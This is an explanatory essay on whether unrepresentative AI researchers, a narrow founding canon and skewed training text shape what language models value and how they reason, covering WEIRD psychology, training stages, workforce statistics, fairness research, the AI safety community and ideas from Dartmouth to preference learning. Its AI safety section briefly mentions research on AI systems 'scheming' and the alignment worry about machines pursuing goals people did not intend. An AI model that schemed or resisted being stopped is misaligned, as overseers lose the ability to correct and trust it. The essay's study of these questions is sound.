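# Narrow perspectives in AI research and training data, and their effect on what AI systems value and how they reason

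## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

A large language model is a program that produces text, made by training a neural network on a very large body of human writing. People ask the assistants built on these models for facts, help at work and advice about their own lives. Some researchers in computer science, psychology and anthropology argue that the assistants answer from a narrow perspective. They say that the people who build AI are an unrepresentative group, working from a small stock of founding ideas and from text written mostly by a few populations. As a result, they argue, a system meant to reason like people in general reasons like only some of them. Many of these critics add that a more representative field would produce systems with better values and judgement.

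Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, gave a very short version in 2016, when she wrote that AI "will reflect the values of its creators". *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, quotes the line and lists unrepresentative development teams among the sources of bias. Crawford's sentence goes from the makers to the product in one step. Spelled out, the argument has five links:

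1. The people who build AI are unrepresentative of the people it affects.
2. The field's canon is narrow. (The canon is the small set of papers, textbooks, benchmarks and assumptions that researchers treat as their starting point.)
3. The text that developers train models on is narrow.
4. Models inherit this narrowness in their values and their reasoning.
5. Wider representation would correct it.

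Any of these can fail while the others hold. Engineers from one city could collect text from every literate society, and a team from sixty countries could download the same English-heavy web pages as everybody else. Narrow text may not determine how a finished assistant behaves, since developers keep training the model afterwards. Changing the text does not always help either. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), a study of tutoring in Nepal, cites a 2025 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that regional models trained on local languages often kept the Western norms of the models they started from. Even if all the earlier claims are true, the remedy could disappoint, because a wider sample of human opinion includes opinions that the critics themselves reject. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia warn in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (2025) that the risk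 of discriminatory output rises with cultural representation.

The word "narrow" also means different things in different parts of the claim. For the workforce, it usually refers to country, gender or wealth. For the canon, it refers to academic discipline and intellectual tradition, and for text, it refers mostly to language and internet access. Each kind of narrowness needs its own evidence, because a count of women in laboratories doesn't show which languages are in a training set.

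### The argument in full

*Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) makes the most complete case. The final version appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual AI conference. It is a vision paper, meaning it collects other people's findings and proposes a direction, and its ten authors draw on twelve national cultures. They call for AI "for everyone", which performs evenly across groups, with tests and business incentives to match; AI made "with everyone", using varied data sources and annotators (the people who label data); and AI built "by everyone", through a globally diverse workforce.

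Their evidence is most specific on data. Developers gather most training material by scraping the web, which leaves out people with little or no internet access, a group the authors put at 37% of the world's population. They also cite a 2018 demographic study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, then the most popular marketplace for annotation work, in which 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% in India. On the workforce, they argue that developers with limited experience fail to notice harms to communities they do not know. They illustrate this with a story about a diagnostic app that mistakes heat rashes in rural Nigeria for serious disease because its makers never consulted local health workers. The story is plausible, but the paper reports no comparison between models built by different kinds of teams.

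In another of their stories, Maria, who runs a small Romanian start-up, must decide whether to build an assistant for Romania and its neighbours, whose values she shares, or for richer customers in the United States and Western Europe. She has the perspective that the industry supposedly lacks, but she still has a financial incentive to build for the users it already serves. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore treat incentives as a separate problem, which changing who builds AI would not solve.

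A larger worry underlies the practical complaints. The authors argue that human success owes less to individual intelligence than to groups learning from one another across cultures and generations. A few very large models that everybody consults could reduce the variety that this learning depends on. This argument for keeping many perspectives would apply even if the dominant one were accurate and decent.

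In a footnote, the authors say they "do not fully adopt" the term WEIRD for AI, although it appears in their title, because AI's gaps do not match the five WEIRD dimensions. They claim only that AI's coverage is similarly lopsided, above all in who develops it and who benefits.

### Where WEIRD comes from

The term WEIRD comes from psychology. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) used it for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies, who make up most of the subjects in behavioural experiments. The paper relied on an analysis of top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. In those journals, 96% of subjects came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take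 part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

A narrow sample matters little if people hardly vary on the trait being studied, or if the sampled group is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed the comparative experiments available at the time and concluded that psychologists could assume neither. On measures including fairness, moral reasoning and self-image, people varied considerably, and WEIRD subjects were often at the far end of the distribution. The review found the same for susceptibility to a visual illusion, though researchers still dispute this.

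One of their examples shows how a narrow sample can shape a theory. In the Ultimatum Game, one player receives some money and offers a share to another; if the second player refuses, both get nothing. Students in industrialized countries typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject anything below about 30%. Evolutionary theorists could not reproduce this behaviour in a model until they let players know one another's reputations, and they took the result as a sign that humans had evolved a sense of fairness. In some of the smallest societies that researchers later studied, people made low offers and nobody turned them down. If theorists had only seen data from the Tsimane, forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon, the model would have worked without reputations.

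Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted the complaint about samples but doubted this kind of evidence. They argued that people in different places may understand an economic game as a different sort of situation without differing deeply in psychology. Henrich and colleagues had already answered a general form of this objection by arguing that the differences appear across many different methods, and that the same methods find similarities in other domains. Their reply is a stronger defense of the overall pattern than of any single result.

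Writers on AI often cite the 2010 paper for claims it doesn't make. Its authors expected people everywhere to share a great deal, and they listed similarities such as the recognition of basic facial expressions. They left personal values out of the review because researchers already expected values to vary. The paper therefore supports a claim about how people reason and what motivates them, but evidence about the values of models has to come from elsewhere. The error it describes, making false claims about humanity after studying only students, also differs from the problem of training AI on narrow text. Such training affects how a product behaves, and only tests of the product can show how.

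WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) is not a measuring scale, but *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) tested which of its five dimensions mattered. The study put 47 questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in dozens of countries, to GPT-3.5 Instruct, an OpenAI model that was already old, and measured how far its answers were from those of people in 64 countries and territories. In a regression that included all five dimensions, national income was the strongest predictor, with the model's answers closer to those of people in richer countries (a standardized coefficient of −0.47, where negative means a smaller distance). Being Western came next at −0.32, which was only just significant, and education, industry and democracy did not reliably improve the prediction. This suggests that critics who call a model's values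 "Western" may often be describing the values of wealthy countries.

The 2010 paper also includes an early version of the complaint about canons. It says that psychologists' intuitions about what is universal have a poor record because "most scientists are WEIRD". *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* finds the discipline narrow in its theories, methods and institutions as well as its participants. The anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *Culture in the Code*. She argues that the field treats rationality as the optimization of utility, persons as self-contained individuals, and values as quantities that engineers can read off behaviour. She thinks the usual proposals for larger datasets and more inclusive algorithms leave these assumptions unchanged. If she is right, developers could greatly broaden the training text and still build the same kind of system.

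### How developers make a language model

*Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, traces bias both to data and to the settings in which people develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems.

Developing a model begins with a corpus, the text it will learn from. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes their corpus as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that its crawlers collected web pages from March 2024 to July 2026. At this stage, developers choose which sources and languages to include, and in what proportions. If they add synthetic text, they may also pass on the habits of earlier models.

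Developers then filter the text. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which they identify the language and extract the text, clean it with simple rules, remove near-duplicates, screen for safety, and select for quality. Someone has to define "quality". The developers of a German-first model, in *From Data to Device* (2026), built a classifier that scores how educational a text is. That is sensible for a small model, but such a standard probably favours textbook prose over family letters or village gossip. Filtering is also not always technically necessary. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that unfiltered web text gave better results than filtered text once the model was large enough and the training long enough. Outsiders can seldom inspect these decisions. Even when developers publish a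 model's weights (the numbers it runs on), they often withhold the exact data mixture, the filters and the list of rejected sources, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that really came next, its penalty is −log *p*, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over the corpus. The best way to do this is to match the frequencies in the text. Suppose 90 of every 100 sentences beginning "the bride wore" continue with "white" and 10 with "red". The best prediction is then 0.9 for "white" and 0.1 for "red". An assistant that always picks the most likely word will write "white" every time, so a 90% share in the corpus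 becomes 100% in the output. The model still retains the minority pattern, and if the sentence mentions a wedding in Jaipur, "red" may become the more likely word. Narrow text gives a model narrow defaults, but those defaults don't show how much else it can produce when the context calls for it.

Post-training covers all the later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant. Some developers add a stage before it, which *InfiX-V1* (2026) calls mid-training, to bring in longer documents and material closer to the model's eventual tasks. In post-training, developers show the model example answers. In preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, choose between answers, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Many developers also write down principles for the model to follow. Developers decide who the raters are, what instructions they receive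 and what the principles contain. Researchers at USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, say that companies employ raters from a variety of countries but train them to apply standardized Western criteria, so hiring widely may change less than it seems to.

Mihalcea and colleagues distinguish "knowledge bias", which enters mainly with the pretraining data, from "alignment bias", which enters when later training shifts the model towards certain preferences. The distinction matters because developers can fix one and leave the other in place, but outside researchers have difficulty telling them apart. Qi and colleagues tested an explanation that Atari and colleagues had offered in 2023, that lopsided training text causes the lopsided values. They didn't have the training corpus, so they used national internet statistics as a stand-in, which accounted for only part of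 the effect. The rest could come from preference training or from the crudeness of the stand-in.

Finally, the developer deploys the model, choosing markets and languages, writing standing instructions and deciding which tests the product must pass. Users also have some influence at this stage. When Qi and colleagues told the model to answer as an average person from a named country, its answers moved only slightly closer to those of people there.

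### What "perspective" means

People who say that a model has a narrow perspective may have in mind what it knows, what it values or how it reasons. Take a nurse in Nairobi who asks an assistant whether to accept a better-paid job in Canada. Her parents paid for her training, her father is ill, and they want her to stay. (Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put career and family dilemmas of this sort to three AI systems.)

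Answering well requires knowing who looks after ageing parents in Nairobi and how much money relatives expect from someone working abroad. It also requires weighing her parents' wishes against her own ambitions, which is a question of values. The reasoning behind an answer can differ too. Psychologists call reasoning analytic when it separates an object from its setting and applies general rules, and holistic when it starts from the setting and the relationships within it. An analytic reply might list the advantages and drawbacks of each job, while a holistic one might begin with the family and consider how her leaving would affect each member.

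A model's knowledge, values and way of reasoning can vary independently. A model with excellent information about Kenyan families may still advise a Kenyan woman to put her career first, and a model that gives the family great weight may still reason through a table of pros and cons. Henrich and colleagues note that every normal adult can think both analytically and holistically, and that populations differ in which they favour. A model that replies with a list may likewise be capable of reasoning in other ways.

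It is often unclear from a single bad answer which sense is at fault. In another story from Mihalcea and colleagues, an eleven-year-old Romanian boy asks for male role models and is given the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, because he played a significant role in the country's history. They present this as an example of an outsider's view. But the reply is right that Ceaușescu was important, and more Romanian history in the corpus might not have prevented it. The mistake is treating importance as a reason for a child to admire someone.

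## Who does AI research?

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so people who study them count models, papers, patents and job profiles. Each of these measures covers a different group. Paper counts, for example, include a mathematician in Delhi who publishes on optimization but has no say in how a commercial assistant behaves, and leave out an engineer at a large AI company who never publishes but may influence an assistant used all over the world.

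### Countries and companies

The people who build the leading models work in very few places. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, counts "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. In 2025, the United States released 50 of these models, China 30, South Korea five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. Companies made 87 of the year's 95 notable models, or about 92%, while universities working on their own made one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

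Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. Its figures therefore show where developers work, which may not be where they grew up.

Papers come from a much wider group, and China publishes the most. In 2024, China produced 17.8% of English-language AI publications, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. China also received the most citations, with 20.6% against 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States. The United States still had more of the hundred most-cited papers, but its lead over China had shrunk from 64 to 33 in 2021 to 46 to 41. The publication shares are rough because the database listed no country for 39% of the papers.

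Much of the most influential research appears at a few annual conferences, and authorship there has changed quickly. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, sorted the papers at three of these conferences by the income level of the countries where the authors worked. They gave each paper a weight of one and divided it equally among its institutions. Their data, which they updated in June 2026, give these shares for one of the conferences, ICLR, once papers of unknown origin are left out:

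| Income group of the authors' countries | ICLR 2018 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 96% | 68% |
| Upper-middle (includes China) | 3% | 31% |
| Lower-middle (includes India, Nigeria and Bangladesh) | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Low | 0% | under 0.01% |

The low-income countries' share in 2026 amounts to a fifth of one paper, at a conference that accepted more than 5,000. By Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' counts, the rich countries lost more than a quarter of their share, nearly all of it to the next-richest group. This seems at odds with their conclusion that the distribution has become more skewed in recent years.

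India's position in AI research depends heavily on which papers one counts. It publishes more AI papers than the United States, but India and the other countries in its income group together have only about 1% of the papers at ICLR.

### China and the word "Western"

AI research is no longer as Western as critics often describe it. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had become the largest regional contributor to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. KrASIA reported that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among NeurIPS authors, followed by Google and two more Chinese universities. Half of the researchers who presented there had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to figures from The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. China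 now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*.

"Western" is therefore a poor description of the research workforce, though China's lead at the conferences is well short of a majority. All upper-middle-income countries, including China, had 29% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues could place. "Rich countries and China" is a more accurate description, but the research is also concentrated in a few cities. AI World, which analysed the same conference, names Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs.

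Patents offer some indirect evidence on whether the rise of China brought different ideas into AI research or more people working on the same ones. Stanford HAI scored how far each country's AI patents fall into the same technical categories as those of the United States and China, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical portfolios. Most countries resembled both. India and Australia overlapped with each by close to 80%, and Denmark stood out mainly because it patents so much wind and energy technology. These categories are crude, and two inventors who file under the same code may still disagree about what AI systems should value and how they should reason. Still, the patent data give no sign that each country entering the field develops a distinct kind of AI.

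Africa and Latin America still produce very little AI research. Among the 2024 publications that Stanford HAI could assign to a region, 1.3% came from sub-Saharan Africa and 1.9% from Latin America and the Caribbean. A representation ratio divides a group's share of the research by its share of the population, so 1 means proportional. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people, so its ratio is roughly 0.09. Latin America's is about 0.24. None of the newer research hubs that Praas and colleagues list (Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Japan) is in Africa or Latin America.

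The gap is just as wide among specialists in language technology, the field that produced today's assistants. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) sorted researchers on fifteen topics by the continent of their institution. None were in South America. Africa had 2% of the researchers on two topics, bias and speech recognition, and none on the other thirteen. The percentages are all multiples of two, so each topic probably had a sample of about fifty people, which could easily miss a small community.

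Stanford HAI identifies about 11,100 AI authors and inventors in Brazil, slightly more than in Switzerland, which has less than a twentieth of Brazil's population.

### Women

The same dataset, which the company Zeki builds from research papers, data repositories and new models, records gender. In 2025, women's share of AI authors and inventors ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and it was 27.7% in the United States. The share has been flat in almost every country since 2010, although the number of people in the field has grown enormously. Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, at about 22%, are well below India at 28%, so Western countries do not consistently rank above others. The dataset leaves out China, which has the largest national group of researchers.

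LinkedIn published figures in 2026 that cover jobs instead of publications, based on its members' profiles. The figures describe different populations. Some cover people hired in the United States, as in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Others cover the existing workforce at roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management. LinkedIn calls a firm an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to The Persistent. The leadership figure covers "C-suite AI leadership roles at AI companies", in LinkedIn's wording as quoted by the trade site CIO Dive, which is a narrower group than "executives at AI companies".

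| Group | Where | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hires into AI roles, 2025 | United States | 26% | Axios |
| New hires as "member of technical staff", 2025 | United States | 18% | Axios |
| Data annotators | United States | about 50% | Axios |
| AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries | 27% | Carrier Management |
| AI roles at other companies | 27 countries | 31% | Carrier Management |
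| C-suite AI leadership roles at AI companies | 27 countries | 13% | CIO Dive |

For comparison, women took half of the new American jobs outside AI. Within AI, women are well represented among annotators, who carry out labelling instructions, but scarce among technical staff, who are likely to write them. "Member of technical staff" is a common title at AI laboratories for people who combine research with engineering. The median advertised salary for these jobs is $223,000, while annotators earn a median of $51,000.

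AI hiring is narrow in education too. CIO Dive reports that 91% of AI jobs go to people with at least a bachelor's degree.

### Research on fairness

Researchers who study bias in AI come from no wider a range of places than other AI researchers, although many of them write about exclusion. This part of the field can fairly be called Western. *Whose fairness?* covers 692 papers on AI bias, 48.7% of which had first authors in the United States. In general fairness research, which supplies definitions and tests to the rest of the field, the American share was 58.3%. China's share was 1.3%, despite its prominence at NeurIPS.

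The people fairness researchers study are also mostly Western. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed all 416 papers published from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Of the 128 papers that used data about people from identifiable countries, 84% drew exclusively on people in Western countries, and 63% exclusively on people in the United States. Only nine, or 7%, had no Western participants. At CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, the exclusively Western share was lower, at 76%.

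They calculated each country's representation ratio as follows:

ratio = (country's appearances ÷ all countries' appearances) ÷ (country's population ÷ world population)

A country appears once for each paper that has participants from it. The United States accounts for 106 of the 228 appearances (46.5%) and a little over 4% of the world's people, so the ratio of its share of appearances to its share of population is 10.85. India accounts for eight appearances (3.5%) and nearly 18% of the world's people, for a ratio of 0.20. The ratio is unreliable for very small countries such as Iceland, where a single paper produces a ratio of 93.79.

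Septiandri and colleagues also report that 93.6% of all participants were American, but this figure needs care because they counted a dataset's participants once for every paper that used it, to show the weight of popular datasets. The thousand people in a German credit dataset, for example, were counted as 13,000.

This reuse accounts for much of the American presence. Seventy per cent of the papers used only ready-made datasets, and the two most popular were Adult Income, drawn from American census records, and COMPAS, which contains records of American criminal defendants. Many papers used such data to study how algorithms treat Black, Hispanic or Native American people, and a study of American courts should use data on American defendants. But it is a problem when researchers elsewhere adopt a method that nobody has tested on people outside the United States.

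At FAccT, papers with authors in several countries did not study significantly less educated, industrialized, rich or democratic populations than other papers did, but there were only 32 such papers, too few to settle whether international teams choose different populations. In a comparison of 1,076 CHI papers, international teams were less likely to study only Westerners.

### The AI safety community

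AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Many work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. AI safety has far fewer researchers than machine learning as a whole, and it has its own funders, forums and training programmes. The national statistics contain very little information about these researchers.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, studied how this community forms and spreads its beliefs. They examined four sites: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. These sites reinforce one another. For example, a student might discover the forums through a campus group, take career advice from the same network, and then join a company where colleagues cite research from those forums. Ahmed and colleagues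 argue that outsiders need to understand this culture before they can judge the claims it produces. Their account explains how an idea could spread without much outside scrutiny, though many sound ideas have also spread through close networks.

The AI safety field is held together partly by money. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, most organizations in the field depend on donors who worry about very powerful AI and often have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to AI safety work since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, housemates and partners are often the same people.

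Their publishing habits limit their contact with outsiders. Many post their findings on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, which requires new members to win the trust of existing ones. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding mainstream conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

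Transformer describes some problems this causes. Academics in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings, rediscover methods that already exist. Another group of researchers compares work on "scheming" by AI systems with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, whose investigators saw what they hoped to see. They point out that most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed very powerful AI was close.

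The best available survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), covered only about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong. Most were under 30, and 84% were men. About 55% called themselves at least somewhat politically progressive, and four people called themselves conservative. Because recruitment ran through one forum, the survey probably over-represents people who fit its culture. It may also over-represent beginners. Berg and colleagues gave $40 to charity for each eligible response, and the largest share of the money went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme.

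The respondents generally thought that their field was not on track to solve alignment and that its current projects left many plausible approaches unexplored. More than 55% wanted it to draw on more disciplines. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, but respondents mistakenly believed that most of their colleagues did.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the complaints that two camps, which it calls Ethics and Alignment, make about each other. The Ethics camp says that Alignment consists mainly of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, who mistake their own priorities for humanity's and overlook harms to people unlike themselves. The Alignment camp replies that its critics dismiss catastrophic risk without good arguments, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.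 Bristow and colleagues regard these portrayals of each other as stereotypes, but accept that differences in background and privilege may partly explain the camps' different priorities.

The reply about catastrophic risk is logically sound, since an argument is not false just because similar people make it. But it does not address the complaint about what similar people overlook. The Ethics camp has a related problem, because researchers at FAccT, the conference most closely associated with it, have studied mostly Americans.

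The community's closeness also has a practical defence. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and federal agencies are still reluctant to fund it. Without private donors and a few committed friends, much of the early work might never have happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, adds that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time given how quickly AI is changing. All this explains well how the community became so closed, but it is a weaker reason to stay closed now that the field no longer has to rely on people who already know each other. The subject is now popular in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a leading training programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

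### Nationality, gender and viewpoint

Most of these statistics record where people work, which can differ from where they grew up. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) describes American strength in AI as built on Chinese talent, so an "American" model may owe much to people who grew up in China. *WEIRD FAccTs* describes its four authors as men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, but they worked at a laboratory in Cambridge, so a count by institution would list the paper under the United Kingdom.

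Birthplace would be a better measure of background, but it is a weak guide to what a person thinks. A Nigerian engineer with a Stanford doctorate and ten years in San Francisco may have more in common with her colleagues there than with a farmer in Kano. She may also notice things those colleagues miss. Counting researchers by birthplace cannot show whether either is true. Whether developers' backgrounds change the systems they build is a separate question.

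Gender is a similarly limited measure of how varied researchers' perspectives are. Berg and colleagues report that men and women in alignment hold meaningfully different views, for instance on whether the work requires an engineering background. That difference would make the gender ratio important, but men outnumbered women about nine to one in their sample, so the comparison rests on roughly a dozen women. The most extreme imbalance in the survey was political. Conservatives made up about 3% of respondents, which counting researchers by nationality or gender would not have revealed.

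## What assumptions does the founding research make?

AI researchers work in more countries than they did ten years ago, but they mostly learn the subject from the same books and papers. Critics call this canon narrow because it draws heavily on logic, mathematics and economics, and very little on anthropology, history or philosophy from outside Europe and North America.

### Thinking as symbol manipulation

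The field takes its name from a 1955 funding proposal. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten men to study "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College for two months. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules.

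Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop, built a research programme on that idea. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by searching through sequences of symbolic steps. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon made the underlying assumption explicit. They defined a physical symbol system as one that holds patterns that stand for things, combines them into expressions, and has procedures for creating and changing those expressions. They proposed that a large enough system of this kind could behave intelligently, and that anything intelligent would turn out to be such a system. If so, intelligence doesn't require a particular body or an upbringing among other people.

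Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaces the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Typing keeps physical abilities out of the contest, but the interrogator's idea of normal conversation becomes the standard. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and an opinion on whether Dickens's Mr Pickwick brings Christmas to mind. Even a very intelligent forager-farmer from the Bolivian Amazon would do badly on these questions.

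The early texts were more varied than this summary suggests. The Dartmouth proposal listed networks of artificial neurons among its topics, and Turing suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it. These founding texts therefore included the idea that machines might learn from experience, although symbolic methods dominated the field for decades.

### The early critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people do not work by following rules. An experienced driver, for example, brakes without consulting any. Rules also lead to a regress, because to apply one you must know which features of the situation matter, and a further rule for picking out those features raises the same problem. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, their needs and the culture they grew up in make some things stand out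 as relevant. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, European philosophers outside the tradition that AI researchers knew.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system was designed for users who followed a set plan for each copying job. It tracked their progress through changes in the machine, such as a pressed button, but couldn't detect what they said. Sometimes users made a mistake that the system registered as a correct step in some other procedure. It then displayed the next instruction, which they took as a sign that all was well. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources to orient themselves, and that what they do depends on circumstances as they arise.

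Suchman opened the book with a comparison anthropologists had made between European navigators and those from the Micronesian islands of Truk. A European navigator charts a course in advance and steers to stay on it, while a Trukese navigator starts with a destination, responds to the wind, waves and stars, and could not describe the whole course beforehand. She believed Europeans also improvise far more than their own descriptions suggest. If she was right, AI researchers had taken one culture's way of describing action and built it into machines as a theory of how action works.

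In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam asked whose knowledge the symbolic systems contained. She traced the psychological basis of Soar, a general problem-solving system that Newell helped to create, to experiments in which a few technically educated young men at an American university solved puzzles. Henrich and colleagues made a similar complaint about psychology's samples twelve years later. Adam also examined Cyc, whose engineers typed in millions of everyday facts meant to represent the common sense that all people share. She thought these facts were closer to the common sense of professional men like the engineers. Such a database could also hold little of the knowledge that people rarely put into sentences, including much of the skill of caring for children or running a home, work done mostly by women.

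Philip Agre, who trained at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, offered an explanation in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) for why these criticisms had so little effect at the time. Researchers used words such as "planning" both for a precise programming technique and for almost anything people do on purpose. If a critic denied that people plan in the technical sense, researchers would reply that people obviously plan in the loose sense. Researchers also expected anyone who rejected their approach to supply a working program based on a better one. Agre and his colleague David Chapman did write such a program, which played a video game by reacting to its surroundings, without planning in advance. But Agre thought researchers also had to learn to question the concepts they built with. This is one insider's account, and it does not compare AI with other sciences, which may resist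 outside criticism just as firmly.

### The rational agent

In the 1990s, a more abstract idea took over as the field's organizing principle. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the standard textbook, presents AI as the study of rational agents. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a rational one chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

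EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, and U(*s*) measures how good that outcome is. Suppose a taxi's fast route is worth 10 if the road is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and the road is clear four times in five. The fast route's expected utility is 8, so it is a better choice than a slow route that is always worth 7.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes Russell's definition of machines as intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". This definition applies equally well to a program made of logical rules and to a neural network. It also takes the goal as given, so a machine could count as highly intelligent while pursuing something worthless.

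Research on alignment begins from this gap. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily stop should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Three later writers shaped how the field understood the problem:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further in one another's company, and only to the extent that those wishes agreed.
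- Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not acquire decent values just by becoming cleverer.
- Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should begin uncertain about what those are, and should learn about them from human behaviour.

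All three assumed that human values already exist in people, or would after some idealization, and that a machine could learn and then pursue them, though they disagreed about a good deal else. Yudkowsky did not want a machine to act on whatever people want now, while Russell used "preferences" broadly enough to cover anything a person might care about. According to Gabriel and Ghazavi, most technical work has also assumed one person and one machine, which postpones the question of whose values the machine should learn.

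### Values as preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the resulting outlook "preferentist" and divide it into four claims. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. The third is that aligning a machine with one person means satisfying her preferences, and the fourth is that aligning it with many people means satisfying some combination of theirs. Few researchers defend all four, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most methods rely on at least two.

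In practice, researchers soften the first claim by allowing for mistakes. The usual formula, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice *c* depend on its expected utility:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[U(*c*)])

When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows, they pick the better option more reliably. Developers can use the formula to infer utilities from choices. If β is 1 and raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A must be worth one unit more than B. Preference training pushes a model towards answers with higher inferred utilities.

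A preference score doesn't record why raters chose one answer over another. Some may have found it more accurate and others more flattering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as kindness or dignity, so preferences are not basic facts about them. A machine that learns only the preferences doesn't learn those reasons and concepts, and may predict badly what people would prefer when the situation changes.

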